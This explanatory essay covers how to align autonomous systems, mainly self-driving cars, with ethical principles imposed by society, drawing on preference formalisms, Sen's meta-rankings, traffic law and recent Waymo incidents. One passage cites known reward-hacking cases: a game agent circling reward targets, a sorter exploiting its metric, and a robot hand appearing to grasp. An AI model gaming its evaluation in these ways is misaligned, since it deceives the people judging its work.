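# Aligning autonomous systems with ethical rules imposed by society

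## What it means to impose ethical principles on a system's choices

An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a self-driving car, that chooses among courses of action without a person approving each choice. Its designers usually give it a goal, or a description of what its user likes, and let it work out how to pursue it. Other people will consider some of the possible methods wrong. Aligning autonomous systems with ethical rules means building them so that their choices respect principles that come from neither the user nor the goal. The subject draws on artificial intelligence, moral philosophy and the economic theory of choice.

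Suppose such a car is taking a passenger home through slow evening traffic, and drivers in the side roads are waiting for someone to let them in. The car has right of way, and the local traffic code doesn't oblige it to let anyone in. It can get its passenger home four minutes sooner by closing every gap, but if it leaves a gap now and then, as a considerate driver would, several strangers get home earlier.

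### Preferences, limits, law and ethics

The passenger's wish to be home early is a subjective preference, which orders the options by what the user wants or what serves the system's goal. Rossi and Mattei (2018) give nearly the same example in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, of people who would like to drive as fast as possible to get home sooner but are held back by laws and social norms. They mention laws and norms together, but for the car it helps to distinguish between laws, norms and absolute limits.

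A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable outcome must meet. An outcome is one complete option, with every feature of the decision specified. Driving along the pavement among the pedestrians would save the car still more time, but no amount of time saved makes that acceptable. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) give the example of a rule against killing, which removes every scenario that involves a killing, whatever its other merits. A soft constraint can be satisfied to different degrees, each with its own cost or preference value. Leaving gaps for other drivers looks like a soft constraint, because letting in three drivers on the way home is better than letting in none, and nobody expects the car to let in everyone.

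Whether a rule is a law is separate from whether it is a hard constraint, because the first depends on where the rule came from and the second on how it affects a choice. An engineer may treat the legal ban on crossing a solid white line as absolute, or may let the car cross the line to get around a cyclist who has fallen. Some hard constraints come from the manufacturer's safety engineering rather than from a statute. Traffic law also leaves much conduct open, including how to treat the waiting drivers. A community can hold that drivers ought to let others in, and think badly of those who never do, without any court enforcing it. Because this ethical principle is not law, an engineer who wants the car to respect it has no statute to copy from.

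### What value alignment means

Researchers use "value alignment" rather loosely. Rossi and Mattei describe it as the idea that an agent may pursue only goals that fit human values and so benefit humans. This leaves open whose values these are and what happens when the user does not share them. In the narrower sense that matters for the car, value alignment means making a system's choices agree with ethical principles that come from outside its own goal or its user's wishes. A car that closes every gap because its passenger is in a hurry is out of alignment in this sense, even though it does what the passenger wants.

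So value alignment differs from getting a system to do what its user or designer wants, which is itself a difficult problem. Rossi and Mattei repeat some well-known failures from a list collected by researchers at the AI company DeepMind. A program in a boat-racing game circled the same reward targets instead of racing. A sorting program always returned an empty list, because the evaluation metric counted that as sorted. A robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it appeared to grasp it. Rossi and Mattei take these cases as a reason to limit what a system may do in pursuit of its objective, but the cases only partly support that conclusion. Fixing them all would give the designers the race, the sorted list and the grasp they wanted, but the same kind of fix would not help the drivers waiting in the side road, because nobody's goal included them.

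Finding out what people value is another separate task, and evidence of what they do or think does not by itself settle how a car ought to drive. Researchers could survey drivers about letting other cars in, or study recordings of thousands of junctions, and learn something true about those drivers. But in a city where most drivers close the gap, a car that learned accurately from the recordings would close it too. People's conduct may also fall short of what they say they believe, and then somebody has to decide whether to use the survey or the recordings.

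Imposed principles come from an outside source, take priority over the decision maker's preferences, and may conflict with them. Rossi and Mattei use the term "exogenous priorities" for priorities that arise outside the decision maker's own tastes, which can include moral, ethical, religious and business values. In one of their examples, a doctor prescribes a diet for a patient. The guidelines come from somebody else but serve the patient's own health. In another, a film recommender for children earns a high reward for suggesting a film the child enjoys, but a parent wants to override the child's wishes and have it withhold certain films.

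How much priority the principles should have is not entirely clear. Rossi and Mattei write that people prioritise principles over preferences, but they also ask how to set the relative weight of the two. Under strict priority, the car leaves the gap however late its passenger will be, whereas with weights, a long enough delay would lead the car to close it. One system they describe has a parameter that the designer can vary smoothly between following only the learned constraints and following only the reward, in which case the designer has imposed nothing. Another system follows the user's preferences as long as they are close enough to the principles, and corrects decisions that stray too far. In both systems, someone must choose a number that determines how firmly the principles bind.

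### Total and partial orderings

Preferences and principles can both be expressed as an ordering, which ranks some options above others. No option can rank above itself, and if one option ranks above a second and the second above a third, the first must also rank above the third. A total ordering ranks every pair of different options, while a partial ordering may leave some pairs unranked.

An autonomous car approaching a side road where a driver is waiting has three options. It can close the gap ahead and drive on smoothly, leave a gap by braking gently, or leave a gap by braking sharply. The passenger prefers them in that order, since closing the gap saves time and sharp braking is unpleasant. This ordering is total. Two ethical principles are that, other things being equal, it is better to let the waiting driver in than to shut them out, and it is better to brake gently than to startle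 whoever is behind. Statements of this form are the building blocks of CP-nets, a compact notation for preferences. Under these principles, braking gently to leave a gap is better than both alternatives, but closing the gap smoothly and braking sharply are unranked against each other, because each is better in one respect and worse in the other.

| Pair of options | Passenger prefers | Principles favour |
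|---|---|---|
| Close up smoothly, or leave a gap gently | Close up smoothly | Leave a gap gently |
| Leave a gap gently, or leave a gap sharply | Leave a gap gently | Leave a gap gently |
| Close up smoothly, or leave a gap sharply | Close up smoothly | Neither |

Two unranked options differ from two tied ones because a small improvement to one of them may well leave them unranked, whereas it would break a tie. For example, if closing up were exactly as good as braking sharply to leave the gap, braking a little less sharply would make leaving the gap the better choice.

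The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen draws a related distinction in his lecture *Reason and Justice*. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better. Suppose the car has detected the waiting driver too late to brake gently. The two remaining options are both maximal, but neither is optimal. The principles do not rank these two options against each other, so the passenger's preference can decide between them without overriding any principle. A partial moral ordering therefore leaves the user some choices that a total ordering would settle.

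### Sen's ranking of rankings

Sen approached the relation between preferences and morality by criticizing economic theory, much of which used a single ordering to describe both a person's welfare and her choices. In *Rational Fools* (1977) he distinguished two ways in which concern for others departs from self-interest. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes the central passages. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, because their suffering affects your own welfare. You act from commitment if the knowledge leaves you feeling no worse but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Commitment, in Sen's words, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". It is the closer model for a car with imposed principles, which has to choose an outcome that ranks lower in its preference ordering.

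The economist John Harsanyi gave each person two orderings, one for subjective preferences and one for ethical preferences. Sen thought this an advance, but objected that it provides no basis for choosing when the two orderings point to incompatible actions. He proposed ranking the orderings themselves: "We need to consider rankings of preference rankings to express our moral judgments". *Amartya Sen’s commitments* illustrates this with a person who says "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more". This person is ranking two orderings of the menu, and may choose the vegetarian dish because of that higher ranking while still preferring the lamb.

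Sen had proposed the idea three years before *Rational Fools*, in *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974). An undated note, *Morality as Meta-Ranking*, restates it formally. Let *A* be the set of mutually exclusive combinations of actions open to the agent, and let *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on be rankings of *A*. A meta-ranking, which Sen calls a morality, is a partial ordering of those rankings. The morally best ranking is at the top, and Sen presumes that nobody attains it in practice. The car's three options have six possible total rankings, and a morality in Sen's sense partially orders those six by which are better to have.

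Judging whole rankings has practical value. Sen applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone would do better if nobody acted selfishly. The evening queue can work like that. Each driver gains by closing the gap, but if they all close it, everyone waits longer in side roads. If the drivers all acted on a more considerate ranking than their own, they could all get home sooner, which is a better result even by their own selfish rankings.

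Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, describe a moral code in a form that a computer could use, as a structure that ranks preference orderings using a notion of distance. They fix one ordering as the moral reference and count other orderings as more moral the closer they are to it. The same distance can measure how far a person's or a group's action deviates from the code. At the time, they knew of no adequate work on such a distance for preferences written in compact form.

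Their version is narrower than Sen's, in which a meta-ranking need not be based on distance. A simple distance can miss how serious a departure from the moral ordering is. For example, a moral ordering might rank letting a driver in above closing the gap, and closing the gap above driving along the pavement. If one agent swaps the top two options and another swaps the bottom two, each has reversed one pair, so a count of reversed pairs puts them equally far from the moral ordering. The first agent's reversal is rude, while the second's could endanger pedestrians. Sen's scheme can rank the first agent's ordering above the second's, but the count can do so only if it weights each reversal by its seriousness.

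*Morality as Meta-Ranking* objects to Sen on other grounds, arguing that he has defined a value system, whereas a morality is a ranking of rules of social behaviour. The objection has some force for cars, because traffic codes consist of rules and engineers may find it more natural to rank rules than every possible outcome. But a ranking of rules still has to yield a choice among outcomes when the car reaches the side road, and one can then compare it with the passenger's ordering as before.

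### Written rules and learning from examples

People can impose ethical principles on a machine by writing explicit rules for its behaviour, which is a top-down method. In a bottom-up method, they give it examples of right and wrong conduct to learn from, as when a parent marks films that a child may or may not watch. Rossi and Mattei note that researchers also combine the two methods.

An advantage of written rules is that people can read them, and Greene and colleagues cite the law as proof that people can codify much of common-sense morality. But a machine that has to apply a rule such as "Don't kill" must work out which movements of the steering wheel would amount to killing in its situation. Even a well-understood rule can fail. Applied strictly, it may produce a result that nobody would accept. For example, a car that stopped for every driver at a busy side road would hold up the whole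 queue behind it, perhaps including an ambulance. The rule may also not cover the circumstances, as when the traffic lights have failed and it is unclear who is waiting for whom. Greene and colleagues cite Aristotle's view that a judge needs equity, the capacity to correct or supplement the law by independent judgement in such cases. They see clarifying this notion as a step towards asking how one might build it into a machine.

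Learning from examples avoids having to state the rule, but Loreggia and colleagues describe two drawbacks. The system may be unable to explain why it judged one action more ethical than another, and biased or narrow data will produce biased or narrow judgements. Recordings from the city of closed gaps would have this second effect.

Greene and colleagues sketch a way to combine rules with cost-benefit reasoning, modelled on evidence that human brains produce both kinds of response to a moral dilemma and then evaluate which to trust. A machine might start with simple rules about actions, which reduce the number of options it has to consider, and learn over time when its own cost-benefit estimates are reliable enough to follow. They offer this as one example strategy and say that nobody yet knows how to solve the general problem.

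### Fusing preferences with principles, and bounding the system

Imposing ethical principles is more complicated when several people share a decision. Four passengers in one car may each want to close every gap. The usual technique, preference aggregation, applies a rule such as majority voting to their individual preferences, so the car would close every gap. Greene and colleagues observe that aggregating preferences may lead to an outcome that follows no ethical principle. They ask whether one could represent the principles as the preferences of an additional, dummy agent. In the car, that agent would lose by four votes to one. Giving it a veto would turn its principles into hard constraints, which suits a ban on driving along the pavement but not courtesy, which is a matter of degree.

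They propose replacing aggregation with what they call value/ethics/preference fusion, which must ensure that the agents' preferences are consistent with their moral values and do not override the ethical principles. They would treat basic ethical "laws" as hard constraints and the rest of common-sense morality as prioritized constraints, some of which apply only in certain contexts, with a way of resolving conflicts between them. Because a car can never be certain that no pedestrian will step off the kerb, they would also limit the probability of violating an ethical law. The proposal specifies what a fused decision must satisfy, and the decisions themselves would depend heavily on the method used to resolve conflicts.

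Rossi and Mattei call the general aim "ethically bounded AI". They value freedom because a system that may choose its own path to a goal can find one that people had not thought of. Their example is the move that surprised observers when the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. The same freedom produced the robot hand in front of the camera. Ethical principles should therefore set the boundary within which the system is free to be inventive. The car, for example, may pick any route and speed profile that gets the passenger home and treats other people acceptably.

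Rossi and Mattei want the design to be modular, so that engineers could write the ethical boundary as rules while the system learns its goal from data, or the reverse. Most existing methods used one formalism for both, which makes preferences and principles easy to compare. When the formalisms differ, it is unclear how to measure how far one deviates from the other or what to do when the deviation is too great. Bounded systems can also fail together even when each behaves considerately. For example, if two cars meet at a narrow bridge and each gives way to the other, neither crosses. Rossi and Mattei would like any combination of ethically bounded systems to be ethically bounded itself, but they think it more realistic to hope that designers can infer something about the behaviour of the whole from the ethical behaviour of its parts.

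## What traffic law settles and what it leaves open

Traffic law already gives the designers of a self-driving car much of its ethical boundary. The law fixes which side of the road to drive on, who goes first at a junction and how fast a car may go. But a car could obey every rule and still drive badly. There may be no rule for the choice it faces, or the rule may use words such as "due care" without specifying the conduct required. Following a clear rule may also cause harm.

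### Three kinds of gap

Traffic law settles only part of how a car should overtake a cyclist. German traffic regulations require a motorist to leave at least 1.5 metres in built-up areas and 2 metres elsewhere, so a car that leaves exactly 1.5 metres in town complies. Another half metre would make the cyclist safer, but on a narrow street it would also bring the car closer to oncoming traffic, shifting some of the risk from the cyclist to the car's passenger and people in the other lane. Some experimental planning software calculates how to divide risk among road users, but the regulations contain no figure for this, and they don't address drivers waiting in a side road either.

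Other rules cover a situation without determining what to do in it. Lawyers call a term open-textured when it has clear cases but no definition that decides every future one. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) quote the British definition of careless driving as driving that "falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver". They also quote the Highway Code, the official British guide for road users, which warns that a speed limit is a maximum and not a safe speed in all conditions. The duty of due care applies to a car outside a school on a foggy morning, but an engineer cannot derive a speed from it.

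Strictly obeying traffic law can also do harm. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind an autonomous car in a narrow street, with parked vehicles on one side and an empty pavement on the other. The car could let it through by putting two wheels on the pavement. British law generally makes it an offence to drive there, and the Highway Code advises drivers to avoid mounting the kerb even to make way for an emergency vehicle. A car that follows these rules stays where it is and delays the patient's care.

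Greene and colleagues turn to Aristotle's idea of equity when rules are silent or give an unacceptable result. The cyclist is an example of the first problem and the ambulance of the second. They add that one can often, though not always, describe an unacceptable result as a breach of another rule, which here would be the rule to make way for ambulances. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says an equitable judge decides as the lawgiver would have decided if present. This helps the car's designers with the ambulance, because whoever banned driving on pavements presumably wanted to protect pedestrians, and this pavement has none. It helps less with the cyclist, because a lawgiver who cared about safety would also care about the people in the other lane.

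The open-textured rule fits neither of their categories, because a judge who decides what due care required in the fog is applying the rule, not correcting or supplementing it. But a judge does all three after the event, with evidence and time to think, while a car may have to act within a second. Somebody must therefore make the judgement in advance, when designing the car, or be ready to make it remotely while the car waits.

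### Turning traffic law into program rules

Dutch traffic law is a good test of how much a programmer can write down, because it is fairly short, changes slowly and consists mostly of concrete instructions. Its main parts are the Road Traffic Act 1994 and a more detailed set of regulations from 1990. The rules sometimes conflict, but lawmakers have mostly settled which rule prevails. Traffic signs take priority over general rules, temporary signs over permanent ones, and a police officer's directions over both. If two speed limits apply, the lower one counts.

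A program can store such rules as they stand, together with a ranking that resolves conflicts between them. Alternatively, programmers can write the exceptions into each rule. The rule that drivers keep as far right as possible would then include exceptions for traffic jams on motorways and for directions from an authorised official. The permission to leave the right-hand lane in a jam also needs an exception, because an official may order the car back. Software can generate the rules with exceptions from the ranked rules. Writing out the exceptions has the advantage that an engineer who has programmed the car to choose the fastest lane in a jam can point to the clause that permits this.

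Legislators did not settle every conflict between traffic rules. Drivers who pull out, reverse or change lanes must give way to all other traffic, but this duty can conflict with the ordinary priority rules. The Dutch Supreme Court established in 2002 that the duty prevails. The logic of the rules is still the easier part of the work.

Traffic rules are harder to apply, because the car has to recognise the situations they cover. Road users must not cut across a funeral procession or a military column, so the car has to recognise one. It must also give way to people who move with difficulty, and stop at a yellow light unless it is so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. A human driver can usually see at a glance that a man waving at the roadside is a police officer. If the car's software registers him only as a moving obstacle, the car will avoid hitting him but not follow his instructions.

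Article 5 of the Dutch Act forbids behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic, or that may do so. It applies even where no specific rule does, so the law rarely leaves a situation entirely unregulated. It also overrides any specific rule when following that rule would be dangerous, so a programmer who coded every specific rule perfectly would still not have captured the law.

Court decisions partly show what the general duties involve. Under Dutch law the owner of a motor vehicle is nearly always liable for injuring a pedestrian or cyclist, and the courts expect drivers to anticipate other people's mistakes. One court remarked that cyclists riding in the dark without lights are not unusual in a large city like Amsterdam. But the decisions depend on the details of each case, and they are too few and too inconsistent for a program to infer a reliable rule from them statistically.

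Designers can check a car's behaviour against the law before it goes on the road, build it to reason about the law while driving, or train it until it behaves lawfully. Checking in advance works only for situations the designers can foresee. A car that reasons as it drives has to interpret the law's vague terms. A trained car can be tested, but the tests don't guarantee that it will always obey the law. All three methods need a precise statement of the law, at least so that engineers can verify what they have built.

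For some vague terms, designers can adopt a policy that stays well inside the permitted range. Dutch drivers may not use full beam when following another vehicle at a short distance. A car that dips its lights for every vehicle ahead complies without anyone having to decide what "short" means. But caution can also lead a car to break another rule. Google once capped its test cars at 25 miles an hour on certain roads for safety, and police in California stopped one that was doing 24 in a 35 zone with a queue behind it. They relied on a rule against driving so slowly as to impede the "normal and reasonable movement of traffic", wording that is also open-textured.

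### Speeding and mounting the pavement

Reed and colleagues ask when a driverless car should break a rule for safety. They chose two rules that look simple, the speed limit and the ban on driving on the pavement, and looked at how people discussed them in published responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which reviews the law and recommends reforms. The Commission had received 178 responses from carmakers, police forces, charities, law firms, private individuals and others. Reed and colleagues also informally asked experts they knew about the problem. This method can show that informed people disagree and why, but not how common each view is among the public.

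Some respondents would never let the car speed. They argued that limits reflect the physics of impacts and reaction times, and that any tolerance would soon become the real limit. They said human drivers are allowed some tolerance because speedometers used to be inaccurate and attention can lapse briefly, and that neither reason applies to a computer. In their view, the car should not start a manoeuvre that requires speeding, or should abandon it if already under way.

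Others would let the car exceed the limit briefly to finish overtaking before it meets an oncoming vehicle, or while it slows down smoothly where the limit drops. Some wanted it to keep pace with surrounding traffic, so that frustrated drivers would not overtake it dangerously. One suggestion was to allow speeding for at most five or ten seconds. Even these respondents would not let the car go markedly faster than the limit. They were willing to relax an imposed principle for safety, but not for a subjective preference such as a passenger's request to speed.

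The Law Commission had asked about mounting the pavement in three situations, and support fell as the reason became less pressing. A majority accepted it as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority accepted it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving in a narrow street. A minority would never allow it, because children, older people and people with impaired sight or hearing might not get out of the way.

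Some respondents wanted a person in the car to take over for the manoeuvre, but then the car must recognise in time that it needs help and hand over control safely. The trade association for British carmakers suggested redesigning roads to prevent the dilemma. Until emergency vehicles could routinely warn cars by radio, the association would allow cars onto the pavement as a last resort.

The ambulance case is less clear under the full statute. The Road Traffic Act 1988 gives a defence to drivers who can prove that they left the road to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. Dutch law likewise excuses a driver who carefully passes a red light to get a badly wounded person to hospital. If a court would accept the defence, the car that stays put is following a simplified version of the law, and the simplification causes part of the harm. Adding the exception makes the rule less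 harmful but vaguer. The Law Commission found very little case law on what the British exception covers, so the designer would still have to decide which emergencies count.

Reed and colleagues conclude that the existing rules do not suit driverless cars, because they rely on drivers to use judgement in following them and on police and prosecutors to use judgement in enforcing them. A person who briefly goes slightly over the speed limit probably won't be penalised, often because nobody noticed. A driverless car records its speed continuously, so there would be evidence of every such offence, and the authorities would have to prosecute each one or decide openly which to overlook.

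Reed and colleagues reject writing new rules specially for driverless cars, because the respondents could not agree on what to write even for these two rules. Each proposed exception also raises questions. If a car may mount the kerb when this is safer than staying in the road, someone must specify how it compares the risks, how clear the pavement must be and who steers it back. The situations that matter most are unusual ones, which drafters cannot list in advance.

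They would not leave the matter to machine learning either. Collisions are rare, so no set of training examples will cover all the circumstances that lead to them. Training a car on examples of good driving does not teach it the principles behind good driving, and the car cannot justify its decisions in court. This last point is weaker than the others, because engineers might be able to use the car's records to give a court the explanation it needs.

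### Ethical goal functions

Reed and colleagues instead propose an "ethical goal function", a mathematical function that gives a value to each course of action open to the car. People would write the function and a public authority would adopt it. The car would take the action with the highest value. The value of a given speed might depend on the risk of collision, the weather, the state of the road and the vehicle, and the behaviour of other road users. Learned software would still recognise objects and handle routine driving, supervised by a layer of explicit rules and values.

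The ambulance example shows how such a function would work. Suppose the car estimates that staying in the road adds 1 in 10,000 to the patient's chance of dying, while mounting the kerb carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a pedestrian it has failed to detect. If the function gives both deaths equal weight, the car should mount the kerb. If it gives a death the car causes on the pavement more than ten times the weight of a death the car fails to prevent, the car should stay in the road. The function expresses the disagreement precisely, as a difference in this weight, but somebody still has to choose the weight.

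Reed and colleagues want the function to cover the whole event as it develops, not only the final result. That includes who acts, what kind of action it is and how other people perceive it. For example, two cars might both let the ambulance through without hurting anybody, but one might drive alarmingly close to a person sitting outside a café. They call this framework "augmented utilitarianism" and intend it as an empty structure in which a society specifies what matters to it and how much. They also claim that it is not subject to certain impossibility theorems about ordinary utility functions, but they rely on earlier work for this and give no derivation.

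They consider using the function only in exceptional or high-risk situations, much as the law lets human drivers break a rule in an emergency. However, someone would then have to define those situations in advance, the same problem that led them to reject new rules. A function that operated all the time would avoid this, but it would also affect ordinary driving, where the existing rules mostly work well.

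Under their scheme, an international body, such as the United Nations working party on road safety, would create the framework, and a ministry in each country would set the values. The public would take part before any legislation and could watch or experience simulations of the resulting driving, including rare events. Governments would revise the function as experience accumulated. A car crossing a border would switch to the local version. Manufacturers could still offer a sporty or a comfortable ride, as long as it stayed within the function.

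Reed and colleagues would not let owners change a car's ethical rules, so they oppose the "ethical knob" that Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed in 2017, which would let a passenger choose whether the car favours other people, favours its passengers or treats everyone equally. They object that a pedestrian could die because a passenger chose a selfish setting. Carmakers would also still decide how the car behaved under each setting.

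One worry about goal functions is legal certainty. A speed limit tells everyone in advance what is lawful, but a pedestrian at the kerb cannot work out what an approaching car will do if its behaviour depends on a weighted sum. Reed and colleagues also stress predictability. They cite a study in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be hit from behind, perhaps partly because of where and when they stopped at junctions. They respond to the worry about uncertainty by arguing that manufacturers would have a clear standard to design for, and could use it after a collision to show that the car had acted properly.

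This reply helps the manufacturer more than the pedestrian, and it covers only part of what a court would need to know. A car could apply the approved weights perfectly and still kill someone because it estimated the chance of a hidden pedestrian at 1 in 100,000 when it was 1 in 1,000. The court would have to examine that estimate, which no minister had approved.

The proposal is stronger on the other worry, accountability. Without a public function, carmakers would decide how to distribute risk among people who never bought their cars. Reed and colleagues give that decision to legislators and make an elected minister answerable for it. But they also write that regulators need not understand AI or utility functions, and a minister can hardly answer for numbers whose effects she cannot follow. Simulations would help if they let her judge the driving that the numbers produce.

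Reed and colleagues report that everyone who voted in an online poll at a 2021 conference agreed that safety should come before comfort and travel time. That priority would settle what to do when a passenger is in a hurry, but not the ambulance case, where somebody's safety is at risk whichever way the car moves.

### What official texts require beyond obedience

In 2017, a German government ethics commission published a report on automated driving systems. Its sixth rule states that introducing them may be ethically mandatory if they can reduce harm. The report also puts human life above animals and property, and rejects choosing between potential victims by age, sex or other personal features.

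The Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 made some of this binding. As enacted, it requires a car to comply with traffic law and to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. The system must give human life the highest priority, and it may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The Act does not settle whether the car should hit two people to avoid hitting three, a type of question researchers have asked the public in large surveys.

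Under the Act, if a delivery van blocks the lane and the car could continue only by breaking a rule, such as by crossing a solid line, the car must put itself in a state of minimal risk, for instance by stopping. It must also suggest a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. This leaves something like Aristotle's equity to a human but causes some delay. The procedure suits the van case better than the ambulance case, because a car with an ambulance behind it may be able to continue lawfully while holding up the patient. A decree of June 2022 added detailed requirements for approving and operating such vehicles.

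In a 2020 report for the European Commission, an expert group led by Jean-François Bonnefon made twenty non-binding recommendations. The first, as Reed and colleagues quote it, is that driverless cars should reduce, or at least not increase, physical harm to their users and other road users compared with a suitable benchmark from conventional driving. The fourth calls for careful consideration of when the cars might depart from traffic rules. Three of the goal-functions paper's five authors, including Reed, also belonged to the expert group, so the paper develops the group's position rather than testing it independently.

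Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires that a self-driving vehicle be capable of travelling "safely" and "legally". A vehicle travels safely if it drives to an acceptably safe standard, and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Parliament therefore accepted that even an approved car will sometimes break a rule. The Act also requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles. These must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles.

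The "careful and competent driver" standard comes from the law on careless driving, and it is as open to interpretation in the new Act as it was in the old one. The safety principles resemble the publicly chosen standard that Reed and colleagues wanted, but they are not a function that a car can maximise, so engineers would still have to turn them into speeds and distances.

### Driverless cars on American roads

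Some of the best-documented problems involve school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation into cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Media reports had prompted the investigation, which concerned cars that failed to follow the law on stopping for school buses, particularly while children were getting on or off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

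NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's recall notice to the regulator, describes how the fault arose. Waymo's software had features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo updated how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo knew of twelve citations connected with the fault and no collisions. It installed corrected software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

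This broke a clear law about school buses that covered the situation and could have been obeyed without hurting anyone. The software wrongly let one reasonable principle, not obstructing the bus, override another, staying put for the children. The correction prevented this. Dutch lawmakers write this kind of priority between principles into their regulations, and some engineers set it out in "rulebooks" for driving software.

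The violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 of them and wanted Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply and whether it had fixed the software.

On 12 January 2026, after the correction, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children in Austin. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents.

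That was also a clear breach. The human in the loop only had to describe the bus correctly, with no question of equity to decide, and got it wrong. The case is a warning for any scheme that sends hard decisions to a remote supervisor, including Germany's, though the board had not yet determined the probable cause. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, so a car that had learned from the surrounding traffic would have learned to do the same.

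NHTSA later opened another inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

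Other incidents raise the issue of due care. NHTSA (2026) announced a recall because Waymo's software might slow the car for standing water on a higher-speed road but then drive into it and possibly lose control. Driving into a flood can be careless at any legal speed. As a temporary measure, Waymo tightened the weather restrictions on its service and updated its maps.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, is a harder case. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who ran across the road from behind a double-parked car towards an elementary school. The child suffered minor injuries. It was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution" in those surroundings (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

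The investigators also planned to examine whether Waymo's cars keep to posted speed limits near schools, so it is too early to say the car was driving lawfully. If it was speeding, it broke a clear rule. Otherwise, the investigators must decide how slowly a careful driver would have passed those parked cars. Dutch courts would be strict with the car's owner, since they almost never accept a young child's carelessness as an excuse for a collision. But this only determines who pays afterwards, and an engineer would still not know what speed to program.

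## Writing preferences and ethical principles in the same form

Preferences and ethical principles both order the possible decisions, so Loreggia and colleagues consider it reasonable to conjecture that the formalisms AI researchers developed for preferences could also represent principles. If both orderings are in the same form, a program can find the decisions on which they differ and measure the difference as a distance. Engineers can also explain a decision by pointing to the statement it was based on.

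### A trip with eight outcomes

A car has three choices on the way home. It can pass children on the roadside slowly or at the speed limit. It can overtake a cyclist with two metres of room, or with the 1.5 metres that German law requires in town. It can take the main road or a shortcut past a school. Every combination is lawful. The features are independent, meaning that the better value of each does not depend on the values of the others.

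The principles favour driving slowly, leaving plenty of room when passing, and taking the main road. The passenger also wants plenty of room, because close passes make him nervous, and he prefers the main road because the shortcut has speed bumps. He disagrees only about speed, since he would rather drive at the limit.

| Outcome | Departs from the principles on | Departs from the passenger's preferences on |
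|---|---|---|
| Slow, wide, main road | Nothing | Speed |
| At the limit, wide, main road | Speed | Nothing |
| Slow, narrow, main road | Room | Speed, room |
| Slow, wide, shortcut | Route | Speed, route |
| At the limit, narrow, main road | Speed, room | Room |
| At the limit, wide, shortcut | Speed, route | Route |
| Slow, narrow, shortcut | Room, route | Speed, room, route |
| At the limit, narrow, shortcut | Speed, room, route | Room, route |

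Three two-valued features give eight outcomes, but twenty give more than a million, which is too many to rank by hand. A usable formalism therefore has to be compact, so that people can write a short list of statements and a program can work out the ordering from them. Loreggia and colleagues compare three ways of doing this: hard constraints, soft constraints and CP-nets.

### Hard constraints

A hard constraint restricts which values variables may take together, and a solution is an outcome that satisfies every constraint. Loreggia and colleagues think hard constraints suit deontological ethics, which judges actions by duties and prohibitions. An action is impermissible if it is not a solution, permissible if it is one of several, and obligatory if it is the only one.

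All eight trips satisfy traffic law when it is written as hard constraints, so the law doesn't help the car choose between them. If the city also forbids narrow passes, four trips remain permissible. If it forbids the shortcut and driving at the limit past children as well, the slow trip by the main road with wide passes becomes obligatory. If a burst pipe then closes the main road, no trip is permissible, and the constraints give the car no reason to drive carefully past the school rather than carelessly, because both trips violate them.

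Loreggia and colleagues also admit that Kant's tests of duty look nothing like a list of forbidden combinations. They suggest writing a separate constraint problem for each domain. That could work for driving, provided someone has already settled what the duties are.

### Soft constraints

A soft constraint gives each combination of values a grade. To use several soft constraints together, a program needs one rule for combining grades and another for comparing them. With weighted constraints, the grades are penalties, and the best outcome has the lowest total. With fuzzy constraints, the grades run from 0 to 1, an outcome's overall grade is the lowest it receives, and the best outcome has the highest overall grade.

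Suppose that driving past the children at the speed limit has a penalty of 5, a narrow pass has a penalty of 4 and the shortcut has a penalty of 2. Suppose also that, on a fuzzy scale, these three choices have grades of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the better value of each feature has a grade of 1.

| Outcome | Total cost | Worst grade |
|---|---|---|
| At the limit, wide, main road | 5 | 0.5 |
| Slow, narrow, shortcut | 6 | 0.6 |
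| At the limit, narrow, shortcut | 11 | 0.5 |

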